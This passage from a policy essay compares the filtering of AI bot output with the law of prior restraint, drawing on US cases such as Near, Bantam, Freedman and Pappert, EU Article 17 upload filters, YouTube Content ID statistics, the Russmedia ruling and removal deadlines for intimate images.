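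The way a tool refuses also affects how people feel about it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people assess 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' actual reasons for asking made almost no difference to their reactions. The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show that people would keep asking about the subject after a partial answer. Models also rarely gave partial answers on their own.

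Explaining removals to users can also fail. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to Reddit users about comments that moderators had removed. Many early conversations went badly because users became defensive and found the bots condescending, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the bots more casual and less focused on the removed comment. Publishing clearer rules may help only temporarily. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which covers 5,225 communities, reports that members viewed their community's governance more favourably after it added a rule, but that the effect wore off after about six months.

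An AI tool's explanation may also be false. Gao and colleagues found that some users who asked ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini why a request had failed got nonsensical answers. If a separate filter blocked the request, the model that writes the explanation may have no information about the reason. The operator should take the explanation from the filter that made the decision and tell the user whether the filter blocked the request or the output, so the user knows whether to change the request or try again.

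Few AI tools clearly offer appeals, which have the least evidence behind them. The 2025 policy study found that only three of 14 tools had policies mentioning feedback from users who disagreed with a content decision. One user waited five months to recover an OpenAI account. A Midjourney user with many wrongful blocks did not contact support because of the time and effort involved. This evidence does not show whether a fast appeal would make people more willing to write about sensitive subjects.

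When a single joke in a thread is blocked, even an appeal that takes an hour will probably come too late. Giving a useful reason and allowing an immediate second attempt would help more. Appeals matter more when an operator suspends an account or repeatedly blocks the same kind of legitimate work, and they can also reveal errors that affect other users. On Wikipedia, FlaggedRevs did not even notify contributors when a reviewer accepted or rejected their edits.

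### Abuse also silences people

A public bot without effective filters can also have a chilling effect. Citron and Penney (2019) argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* that online abuse is largely meant to silence its victims and often succeeds. Women and members of marginalised groups withdraw from online life after harassment or invasions of their sexual privacy. Citron and Penney maintain that this withdrawal is not inevitable and that the law can help victims speak.

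Wrongly blocking a request may discourage the person who made it, but that person chose to use the bot and can try another tool. Missing a violation may drive away someone who never used the bot, such as a stranger whose photograph it altered. That person can avoid further abuse only by posting less. This is a strong reason to filter attacks on identifiable people more strictly than fiction or political satire.

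The experiments do not show how much speech such filtering would protect. In short Facebook threads, other users wrote about seven fewer comments after the software deleted one, so deletion did not draw large numbers of people into the conversation. But many of the missing comments may have been angry replies, and a count of comments does not measure whether the target of a threat felt able to stay. In the Twitter experiment, 2.9% of the replies to prompted users' tweets were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group. The researchers did not measure whether the people spared this abuse posted more.

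## What the law of prior restraint teaches

American courts distrust prior restraint, an official bar on speech before publication, more than punishment afterwards. Their rules limit governments, so an operator that chooses on its own to filter its bot does not break them. But the courts were responding to problems that any filter can have, such as vague rules, slow appeals and reviewers with a reason to block.

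In the 1920s, Minnesota law let a judge close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper, accused local officials of misconduct. In October 1927 it attacked the police chief for keeping it off the newsstands, and the county attorney then went to court to shut it down, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*. The court barred the publishers from producing any newspaper of that kind.

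The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The state had not needed to show that any of the charges were false. To publish similar charges again, the owners would have had to convince a judge that they were true and printed with good motives. The Court called this "the essence of censorship".

The Court relied on the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that people may publish what they please but must take the consequences. It accepted that some false charges would appear as a result, but said the officials could sue for libel. It also quoted James Madison, who thought it better to leave a few of the press's "noxious branches" than to damage the ones that bear fruit.

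The Court allowed for exceptions, including the sailing dates of troop ships, obscenity and incitement to violence. Sailing dates are the clearest case for blocking publication in advance, because punishing the publisher does not help once the enemy has read the date.

### Requests that distributors dared not refuse

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban anything. It wrote to book distributors, naming publications it considered "objectionable" for people under 18. Its list had more than 100 titles, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. In its letters, the Commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and usually reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

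One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what it had done in response. Silverstein refused new orders for the listed books, collected unsold copies from shops and sent them back to the publishers. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of the books were not legally obscene.

In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Rhode Island's argument that the Commission only gave advice, because the distributors had good reason to treat its notices as threats. The Commission offered no hearing and gave no reasons, and no judge reviewed its list. Adults also lost access to books that the Commission thought unsuitable for children. The Court added that officials may still talk privately with a distributor if they genuinely want to help it comply with the law.

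Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought a publisher with competent lawyers could ignore a notice or challenge it in court. But the distributors received the notices, and the majority observed that a distributor who loses a few titles seldom loses enough money to justify suing. AI operators have a similar incentive to give in, because blocking a user's cartoon costs them almost nothing, while a dispute with a regulator could be expensive.

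The Court called the system a prior restraint even though the books in this case were already on sale. "Prior" meant before a judge had ruled, not before publication. A government demand to delete a published post can therefore raise the same legal objection as a demand to filter posts before publication.

### Safeguards for a film censor

Maryland required cinemas to submit almost every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, challenged the law in 1962 by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but a court convicted Freedman.

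The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court still allowed states to demand films before they were shown, but only with three safeguards that Maryland lacked.

| Safeguard | Maryland's procedure | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film | The exhibitor had to persuade a court that it did | The government should bear the burden when speech is at stake |
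| The censor must license the film or go to court within a brief, fixed period | The board had no deadline, and nobody could show a rejected film during an appeal | If a challenge is too slow or difficult, the censor's decision becomes final in practice |
| A judge must give a prompt final decision | In the only reported case with timings, the first ruling took four months and the final one six | Even a temporary refusal can discourage exhibitors |

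The Court also distrusted censors because their job is to censor, which may make them less responsive than a judge to the value of free expression. It noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. However, the Court cited only three cases, and distributors probably appealed only when they had strong grounds, so the reversals do not establish how often the board was wrong.

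Most distributors had little reason to appeal. Only four states and a handful of cities still actively censored films, so a distributor could show a rejected film almost everywhere else. This made each refusal less harmful, but also made a mistake less likely to reach a judge. Similarly, if a user takes a blocked prompt to another AI tool, the first operator may never learn that its filter was wrong.

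How quickly a decision must come depends on the medium. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a Chicago procedure that took 50 to 57 days before the censor went to court. In *Freedman*, the Court had pointed to a New York law on obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing within about a day and ruled within two days of its end. It suggested that time limits should fit the way cinemas schedule films, since an exhibitor who wins late may have missed the best time to show the film. Even New York's timetable would be far too slow for a bot's joke in a fast-moving thread.

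Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure.

### More than a million innocent websites

In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to block child sexual abuse material that their customers could reach online. The law allowed a judge to order a block, but the attorney general's office used that procedure only once. Otherwise, it sent providers informal notices, and all but one provider complied.

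The providers had no practical way to block a single page. Some blocked a site's numerical address, which thousands of unrelated sites might share. When a provider called Epix did this, its customers lost access to more than 15,000 other sites. Others blocked a whole domain name. Verizon did so to stop one page on Terra.es, a large Spanish online community, and also blocked hundreds of thousands of other sites, including one for a Spanish geological survey.

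In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal district court found that providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400. That is roughly 3,000 innocent sites for each target, or a precision of about 0.03%.

This figure does not measure how much reading people lost, since few Pennsylvanians would have visited most of those sites and customers of other providers could still open them. It also results from an unusually crude method that blocked everything stored at the same address, which a classifier that judges one output at a time does not do. A list of forbidden words is closer to that method because it applies regardless of a request's purpose.

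The judge rejected Pennsylvania's argument that the providers were to blame for blocking lawful material because they had chosen how to filter. Filters that could block a single page were hardly available, and one expert estimated that installing them across Verizon's network would cost "well into seven figures". A law can therefore burden speech when it leaves the method to companies and most of them reasonably choose one that blocks lawful material. The same reasoning might apply to a law that punished AI operators for every missed violation, since heavy over-blocking would then be the sensible response.

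Before it applied for its one court order, the attorney general's office consulted a doctor to make sure the images were illegal. It took no such precaution before sending the informal notices. Officials were evidently more careful when they expected a judge to examine their evidence.

The blocks could also outlast the material. The plaintiffs demonstrated this by buying one of the targeted web addresses and using it for a page about the lawsuit. After 30 days, the office checked that each site was still blocked, but not what it now contained. The court compared this to the ban in *Near*, which restricted future issues of a newspaper because of past ones.

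The court held that both the law and the notices violated the First Amendment. It found no evidence that they had reduced child abuse. It also found that providers could delete illegal material from their own servers without affecting any other site, so in this case removal was much more precise than filtering.

### Whether a more accurate filter would be enough

After the ruling, Stanford CIS's *Secret Pennsylvania ISP Blocking Struck Down* (2004) raised the possibility of a narrower system. Providers would install filters for individual web addresses and switch them on only under a court order. This would avoid most of the accidental blocking.

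Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, the group that had sued Pennsylvania, argues in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* (2020) that screening speech in advance raises problems beyond accuracy, which more sophisticated AI will not solve. Llansó is responding to policymakers and technology companies, who often present AI as the answer to harmful content online.

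*Freedman* supports Llansó on this point. The Court reversed the conviction even though the board would have approved *Revenge at Daybreak* and so had made no mistake about the film. A filter that applied a bad rule perfectly would also block material that ought to appear. But most of the Court's reasoning concerned wrongful refusals and long delays, and an accurate filter that takes a fraction of a second would greatly reduce both. Llansó's objection is therefore most persuasive when a government writes the rules or people have nowhere else to publish.

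Chiao and Harel imagine an infallible button that would stop every assault before it happened. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, so the button would also prevent a comforting hug. A court that acts afterwards can ignore the hug. When a rule is vague or overbroad, it may therefore be better to wait and judge each case.

They find that making a rule impossible to break has a drawback even when the rule is precise. People sometimes change unjust rules by breaking them in public, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her seat on a bus. People can't expose a rule's faults this way if they can't break it. This matters for online speech because ideas about what counts as harassment or bad taste are still changing.

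Chiao and Harel nonetheless support filtering in some cases. For them, the choice between filtering and later removal depends on how closely the rule fits the harm, which kind of error does more harm, how much the public needs to see the rule applied, and how likely the underlying norm is to change. They favour filtering for narrowly defined, high-stakes material on which nearly everyone agrees, such as sexual images of children. They are much more doubtful about filtering misinformation, and suggest imagining the filter under the control of people with very different views. They also argue that when there are too many posts to review afterwards, a filter that occasionally blocks innocent ones may be better.

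The difference between filtering and removal can also be small. Chiao and Harel class removal after a complaint as ex post regulation, but note that very fast removal comes close to prevention. If a post's views have a half-life of 80 minutes, deleting it after five minutes prevents about 96% of them.

In "Rethinking Prior Restraint" (1983), the law professor John Jeffries argued that a court order against publishing something does not necessarily threaten speech more than a criminal law against publishing the same thing, because both discourage people in advance. A vague criminal law can deter more speech than a narrow court order. The U.S. Supreme Court had acknowledged part of this problem in *Near*, where it quoted a warning that punishing harmless publications could make press freedom "a mockery and a delusion".

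Jeffries weakens the case against individual court orders, but he still sees special dangers in requiring people to get an official's approval before they publish. A pre-publication filter is more like that kind of licensing than like a court order, because every output has to pass it.

### Official pressure on a company's filter

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The legal scholar Enrique Armijo argues that a company's automated moderation is protected speech. On this view, users cannot challenge a blocked post under the First Amendment, and governments cannot freely regulate how the company moderates.

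Yet Armijo also thinks that AI filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint. Users get no advance notice and no explanation an ordinary person could understand, and the software inevitably blocks too much. Armijo therefore wants users to have many of the procedural rights that courts require governments to provide.

Maryland could prosecute a cinema owner for showing an unlicensed film, but an operator can usually only refuse to produce or publish something on its own service. The user can still draw the cartoon by hand or post it elsewhere. A company's filter is more like official censorship when a few companies control most of the places where people can reach an audience.

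The legal analysis also changes if officials demand the filter. Suppose a regulator explains to an operator which images are illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for such advice in *Bantam*. If the regulator instead sends a letter that lists political subjects and mentions a possible investigation, the letter looks much more like the Commission's notices in that case. In *Pappert*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered both who sent the notices and how they were worded. They came from a law enforcement office, told providers that they "must" or "should" block a site, and in their final form warned that the office would otherwise go to court.

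Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an operator chose a filter freely. Operators could help by recording every official request and publishing those records when the law allows.

A law can also openly require screening, which some lawyers regard as prior restraint even though a private company runs the software. Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* makes this argument about a clause in a British bill that would have made platforms screen posts and block those that could be illegal. The advice came from a campaign group and concerned a draft, so it is not a neutral account of current British law. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, likewise classes upload filters in the EU as prior restraints.

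*Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) reports that supporters of compulsory screening see it as a way to limit the power of large technology companies and expect it to make online debate healthier. But compulsory screening also has those companies make more decisions about other people's speech, often with little public scrutiny.

### Whose speech a filter blocks

A blocked output may affect the user who requested it, the operator that built the bot and the people who would have read it. If a government orders the block, all of them may have reason to object. If the operator's own filter stops the output, the operator has made an editorial choice, and the user and the readers bear the loss.

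A model's output can deserve protection even if the model has no rights. In *Pappert*, the American Civil Liberties Union could sue on behalf of members who had been unable to read lawful websites. One member, an AOL customer, could not open three sites that she had an interest in reading, although she had not written them. Readers of a bot's posts might make a similar argument even if no human chose the words.

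In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida considered whether AI output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

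The ruling did not hold that AI output is never speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the case. The case also concerned private conversations with a teenager, and a bot's public post about politics would probably have a stronger claim to protection.

In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it can do. Mei says that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has increasingly protected editors' control over what they publish, so laws that regulate how platforms moderate are likely to fail. Mei regrets this and warns that free speech law could become a general veto on regulation.

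In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which the *Pappert* court discusses, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography. Such images did not involve actual children, and courts had denied protection to child pornography mainly to prevent the abuse of real children. The ruling suggests that an image does not lose its protection as speech just because it was made with a computer. But the people who made those images used software as a tool, whereas an AI agent may choose both the subject and the words of a blog post without a specific request.

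Whether AI output counts as speech matters mainly for government rules. If it does, a state that required filters would face more constitutional obstacles and have to justify the requirement much more carefully. Either way, the First Amendment would not stop a private operator from filtering its own bot, so a user whose joke was wrongly blocked would need some other way to challenge the decision.

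### Procedures an operator can adopt

An operator can use the courts' safeguards even if no law requires them. It should begin with narrow categories. Reviewers can apply a rule against "sexual images of an identifiable person who has not agreed to them", and users can understand it, but a rule against "objectionable content" would probably make people guess what it covers, as Rhode Island's distributors had to. Where a category depends heavily on taste or political judgement, Chiao and Harel's argument supports publishing first and deciding individual cases later.

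The operator should also bear the burden of justifying a block. Before a refusal becomes final, the system should identify the rule and the part of the output that breaks it. If neither software nor a reviewer can do this, the output should normally be published. Users should not have to prove that a joke is harmless, though they may be able to supply useful context, such as that the person in a picture agreed to it.

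A refusal should come with a reason, which can name the rule without revealing the exact word or score that triggered the filter.

Quick review is feasible if people review only disputed blocks. In the earlier example of a bot with a million outputs, the filter blocked 10,940. If users challenged 2% of those blocks and each review took two minutes, one person could review them all in a little over seven hours. The operator would still need to spread reviewers across the day, since a user who complains at midnight may not want to wait until noon for an answer.

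*Freedman* also distinguishes a short hold from a final refusal. An operator could hold disputed satire for up to ten minutes, then publish it automatically if nobody has made a decision. The same default would be dangerous for intimate images, because the images the filter is meant to stop would be published whenever reviewers fell behind. The operator should hold those images until somebody has reviewed them.

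The reviewers should not work for the team that runs the filter. If managers judge that team only by the violations it misses, it has the same reason to block as Maryland's censors had. Independent reviewers would have less reason to favour either blocking or publishing if their managers counted both missed violations and wrongful blocks.

Finally, the operator should set an expiry date for blocks on words, subjects and accounts. On that date, someone should check whether the block still stops violations and what else it stops. Pennsylvania's officials checked only that their blocks were still working.

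## What upload filters teach

The European Convention on Human Rights permits prior restraint, but the court that interprets it requires a particularly tight legal framework. EU lawmakers therefore had more room than American ones to require checks before publication. In 2019 they effectively did so for copyright, in Article 17 of a directive that every member state had to write into its own law. The argument that followed was about upload filters, software that checks what users upload and can block it before it appears.

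### What Article 17 demands

Article 17 covers commercial services, such as YouTube, that store and promote large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. It excludes services such as non-profit encyclopedias and online marketplaces. Before the directive, the services it covers were generally not liable for an infringing upload if they removed it quickly after learning of it. Under Article 17, they are themselves liable when a user uploads someone else's work without permission.

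To avoid liability, the service must show that it made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders had identified in advance. It must also promptly remove anything they report and try to stop the same work from reappearing. A service less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million does not have to screen for works in advance, and it has to try to stop reported works from reappearing only once it has more than 5 million monthly visitors.

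The article doesn't mention filters, but in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it. Poland argued that platforms could meet these duties only by having software review every upload before anyone saw it. It expected the software to block lawful material, and warned that a blocked post might no longer be of any interest by the time the mistake was corrected. The digital rights group EFF likewise argued that the threat of liability would push platforms to use error-prone filters.

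Supporters wanted to close what they called the value gap, the difference between what platforms earned from creative work and what they paid for it. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) describes heavy lobbying from all sides. In court, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, denied that the article restricted users' expression and said lawmakers would not be responsible for any restriction that resulted. They also said the vague phrase "best efforts" let each service choose measures to suit its circumstances, and that the article contained a full set of safeguards for users.

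### A duty to block and a duty not to

The Court of Justice agreed with much of Poland's description but upheld the law. It found that Article 17 requires platforms to check uploads in advance, and that platforms with many uploads need automatic tools for this. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to such tools. The Court held that this filtering restricts freedom of expression, and that lawmakers are responsible for the restriction because it follows directly from their law.

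Poland had suggested keeping only the duties to seek licences and to remove reported works. The Court accepted that this would restrict speech less, but thought it would also protect copyright less effectively. It considered the greater restriction on speech proportionate because of the article's safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it means for a platform |
|---|---|
| Lawful uploads must remain available | Blocking them is a breach, even if the platform did its best |
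| Users may quote, criticise, review, caricature, parody and imitate | Every member state must allow these uses, and the platform must tell users about them |
| Rightsholders must supply the relevant information | Without it, the platform is not liable for failing to block a work |
| No general monitoring | Governments cannot make the platform block material whose legality it would have to assess for itself |
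| Complaints and appeals | A person must review disputed blocks without undue delay, and users can also go to an outside body or a court |

A platform must make its best efforts to keep infringing works out, but it must succeed in keeping lawful works available. The Court repeated its earlier view that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression.

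It did not say how accurate a filter must be. Some mistakes are evidently tolerable, since a complaint procedure would be pointless without them. But a regulator setting a limit would first have to choose whether to limit the over-blocking rate or the share of blocks that are wrong, and the two can differ widely for the same filter.

### The bar on general monitoring

EU law has long prohibited member states from making platforms search everything their users post for illegal content. The Digital Services Act now contains this rule for platforms in general, and Article 17 of the Copyright Directive repeats it. At first sight the rule seems to contradict the rest of Article 17, because a filter that looks for one song has to compare every upload with it.

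The Court of Justice resolved this by limiting how much a platform must judge rather than how much it must scan. Governments cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would need to independently assess whether the upload is lawful, a test the Court took from a 2019 case about Facebook posts insulting an Austrian politician. A government may therefore require YouTube to block a complete copy of a film that the studio has identified, but not to work out in advance whether a 40-second extract in a hostile review is a fair quotation.

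The directive allows for cases where platforms can act against unauthorised material only after a rightsholder reports it. Even then, the report must make the infringement clear without a detailed legal examination. EU copyright law uses filtering for obvious cases and removal after publication for many doubtful ones. The ban on general monitoring requirements applies to governments, so a platform can still choose to scan for other things under its own rules.

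### Germany's rules for doubtful uploads

Germany dealt with the doubtful cases before the Court ruled, in a law that took effect in August 2021. The law presumes that some uploads are lawful and protects them from automatic blocking. To qualify, an upload must generally contain less than half of another person's work and combine it with other material. It must also either use very little of the work or carry a statement from the user that the law permits the use. "Very little" means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of a picture, and only counts if the upload earns no significant income.

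If an amateur critic uploads a ten-minute film review that includes 12 seconds of the film, it goes up automatically. If it includes 40 seconds and the filter finds a match, the platform has to tell the critic, who can mark the extract as a quotation. The review then appears, and the studio can complain. The platform has a week to decide, and the review normally stays up in the meantime.

Both rightsholders and users have protections against abuse. A trusted rightsholder can have the upload blocked during the dispute, but only if a person has checked it and leaving it up would do serious economic damage. Users who repeatedly make false statements can be temporarily barred from making more statements.

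The 15-second limit determines what happens to a clip while its legality is unresolved. It does not determine whether the use is lawful, since a longer extract may be a lawful quotation and a shorter one may infringe copyright. A computer can apply the limit without understanding the review, but some infringing clips stay up for a week as a result. The Court of Justice did not examine the German rules, and its judgment left open whether each country's version of Article 17 respects users' rights.

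The EU is now reviewing the whole directive. On May 18, 2026, the Commission asked for evidence on how well it works and on possible new measures (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026) reports that the Commission would rather prepare a separate initiative than reopen a text that lawmakers adopted after a fierce political battle.

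A second consultation, open until November 3, covered generative AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, but did not directly address upload filtering (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). The Hellenic Copyright Organization's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for any proposal. In November, Germany and ten other countries called for new copyright rules for the AI age (Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026)). Major changes to Article 17's filtering duties therefore look unlikely in the near future.

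### 2.5 billion claims and few disputes

The best-known upload filter, YouTube's Content ID, is older than Article 17. It compares uploads with reference files from record labels, film studios and other rightsholders. When it finds a match, the rightsholder can block the video, take its advertising revenue or track its audience. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports the claim figures for 2025.

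| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Content ID's share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42% |
| Claims where the rightsholder took revenue instead of blocking | Over 90% |

Content ID also allows manual claims, so the 99.48% includes claims that people made by hand. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that more than 99% of that year's Content ID claims came from automated detection. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims and 1.13% of the manual ones.

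In 2025 uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes over Content ID claims, or 0.35% of all claims. That is the system's error rate only if uploaders successfully challenged every wrong claim. If they successfully challenged only 7% of wrong claims, then about 125 million claims, or 5% of the total, would have been wrong.

Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a Content ID claim. When a rightsholder takes the revenue, the video stays online, so someone who posted a wedding video with music in the background may lose nothing they care about. A dispute can also lead the claimant to formally request the video's removal. Uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Some of that gap is probably due to worse claims on the web form, since YouTube judged more than 6% of those requests to be likely false assertions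 of ownership.

An uploader can win a dispute even if the claim was valid. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a claim expires if the claimant does not respond within 30 days, and YouTube counts this as a win for the uploader. Some rightsholders may abandon valid claims that are not worth defending.

Evidence from other takedown systems also suggests that people leave many mistakes unchallenged. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content moderation, cites film industry figures from 2013 showing eight formal objections to takedown notices that covered 25,235,151 web addresses. It also cites a study in which Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found questionable legal claims in 28% of the copyright notices they examined from Google's web search. One notice, sent on behalf of the singer Usher, targeted a film of Edgar Allan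 Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*. The two figures come from different sets of notices, so they can't be combined into an error rate, but accuracy alone is unlikely to explain so few objections.

A better way to find errors is to test the filter with material whose status is known. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube and recorded how Content ID responded. They report that it flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers selected the videos for the test, so these rates do not mean that almost half of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong.

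Researchers who studied YouTube's Content ID call the technology advanced and blame its wrongful flags on copyright trolls, people who claim rights they do not have. The system also failed to account for regional differences in copyright, and it protected major labels' music better than independent labels' music. The researchers attribute these imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system.

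### Recognising a work and judging its use

Software recognises a known recording by reducing it to a fingerprint, a compact description that survives changes such as compression or background noise, and then searching each upload for a match. The recording is either in the upload or not, and a person can usually check the result by listening.

Finding a copyrighted song in an upload does not show whether the use is lawful. Suppose 1,000 uploads contain part of the same song, and 100 of them are parodies or reviews that the law allows. A perfect matching system finds the song in all 1,000. If the platform blocks every match, 90% of its blocks are correct, but it also blocks all 100 lawful uploads, and more accurate matching would not prevent this.

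A filter has to identify what a joke is about to recognise a parody, and connect an extract with the comment around it to assess a quotation. News value may depend on facts that are not in the file. For example, one account may post footage of an attack to celebrate it, while another posts the same footage as evidence of a crime.

These harder questions usually arise when filtering an AI bot, because newly generated output rarely has an original to match. Matching can still work when a model reproduces published song lyrics, as in Microsoft's "Hey Jude" example. The operator can also fingerprint each picture it removes and block near copies posted by the bot or its users, much as platforms are expected to do under Article 17 after a rightsholder's report. But a model can generate thousands of versions of the same false accusation, and a fingerprint of one will miss most of the others. To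 catch those, the operator needs a classifier that sorts output by meaning, which will make some errors.

### A marketplace that had to check first

In December 2025 the EU's highest court required a check before publication that has no reference file to compare content against. The case began in August 2018, when someone anonymously placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online.

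A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000, but a second court overturned the award because it saw Russmedia as a mere host. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) takes a much stricter view, based on data protection law. Under the judgment, a marketplace shares responsibility for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publication, it must identify any with sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements, and it cannot rely on the usual exemption for hosts.

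The judgment is hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the Court said these checks are not general monitoring but did not explain why. A platform arguably has to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. Woods contrasts this open-ended search with checking uploads against a database of known child abuse images, which looks more like specific monitoring. She adds that verifying who is posting could make it difficult to stay anonymous.

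Other critics go further. A Verfassungsblog article (2025) argues that the Court is demanding comprehensive surveillance of online communication. According to heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*, a site could wait for a complaint about an ordinary insult, but if the comment also named the target and mentioned their political views, the site would have to check the author's identity and the target's consent before publishing it.

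That reading may be too broad, because the ruling concerned advertisements and a company whose terms let it reuse them for its own purposes. Woods thinks the reasoning could extend to other services, since many have similar terms, allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising. How far it extends is still unclear.

The check has one practical advantage over judging a parody or an accusation. Russmedia would have needed to find out only whether the claim about the woman concerned her sex life and whether she had agreed to publish it, not whether it was true. A bot's operator could ask a similar question when a user uploads a stranger's photograph and requests a sexual picture. Consent would still be hard to verify, and people could submit false proof.

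### Where the comparison with AI output fails

An upload filter receives finished work and can do little except accept or reject it. A bot's operator can also have the model try again, and has the prompt, which may contain evidence of the user's purpose. A request for "a parody of this song about my landlord" shows an intent that might not be clear from the finished audio. But harassers can also call their requests parody, and a German-style statement from the user would have the same weakness.

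Content ID depends on rightsholders who have a catalogue to protect and a financial reason to submit reference files. People can't submit reference files for lies that a bot has not yet told about them. However, an operator that writes its own rules and accepts no outside claims avoids the false ownership claims behind many of Content ID's errors.

Most Content ID claims leave the video online and send its revenue to the claimant. This compromise does not work for other harms, since an operator cannot make a humiliating picture acceptable by sharing its revenue with the victim. A bot's blocks leave nothing online, so Content ID's dispute rate is a poor guide to how many users would challenge them.

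An operator should not copy Germany's waiting period for every kind of output, because later removal does not always undo the harm. A studio that loses a week's income from a film clip can usually recover or seek compensation. But the woman in the Russmedia case could not get the copies of the advertisement back, even though the original was removed within an hour of her complaint.

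## What current law requires before and after publication

Few laws require platforms to remove material as quickly as Russmedia did, and some allow 48 hours. The duty to remove it begins when somebody complains or an official issues an order. Newer rules require safeguards before harmful material appears.

### Deadlines for removal

| Rule | Content | Deadline | What starts the clock | Penalty |
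|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown | Civil penalties |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Intimate images shared without consent | As soon as practicable, at most 48 hours | A report to the platform | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | 1 hour | An order from a national authority | Up to 4% of global turnover for persistent failure |
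| EU Digital Services Act | Anything illegal | "Expeditiously" | The platform's knowledge of the content | Liability for the content; fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaking the Act's own duties |
| India's 2026 rules, on orders | Unlawful content | 3 hours | An order from a court or the government | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
| India's 2026 rules, on complaints | Nudity, sexual images and impersonation | 2 hours | A complaint from the person affected | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
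| X's promise to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Suspected illegal hate and terrorist content | Review within 24 hours on average | A user's report | None specified |

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to have a procedure for removing intimate images published without consent. The requirement covers services that mainly host what users post, so it applies to X but perhaps not to a blog where an AI agent publishes only its own writing. The person in the image must sign a request that says where the image is and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to delete the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

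The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment.

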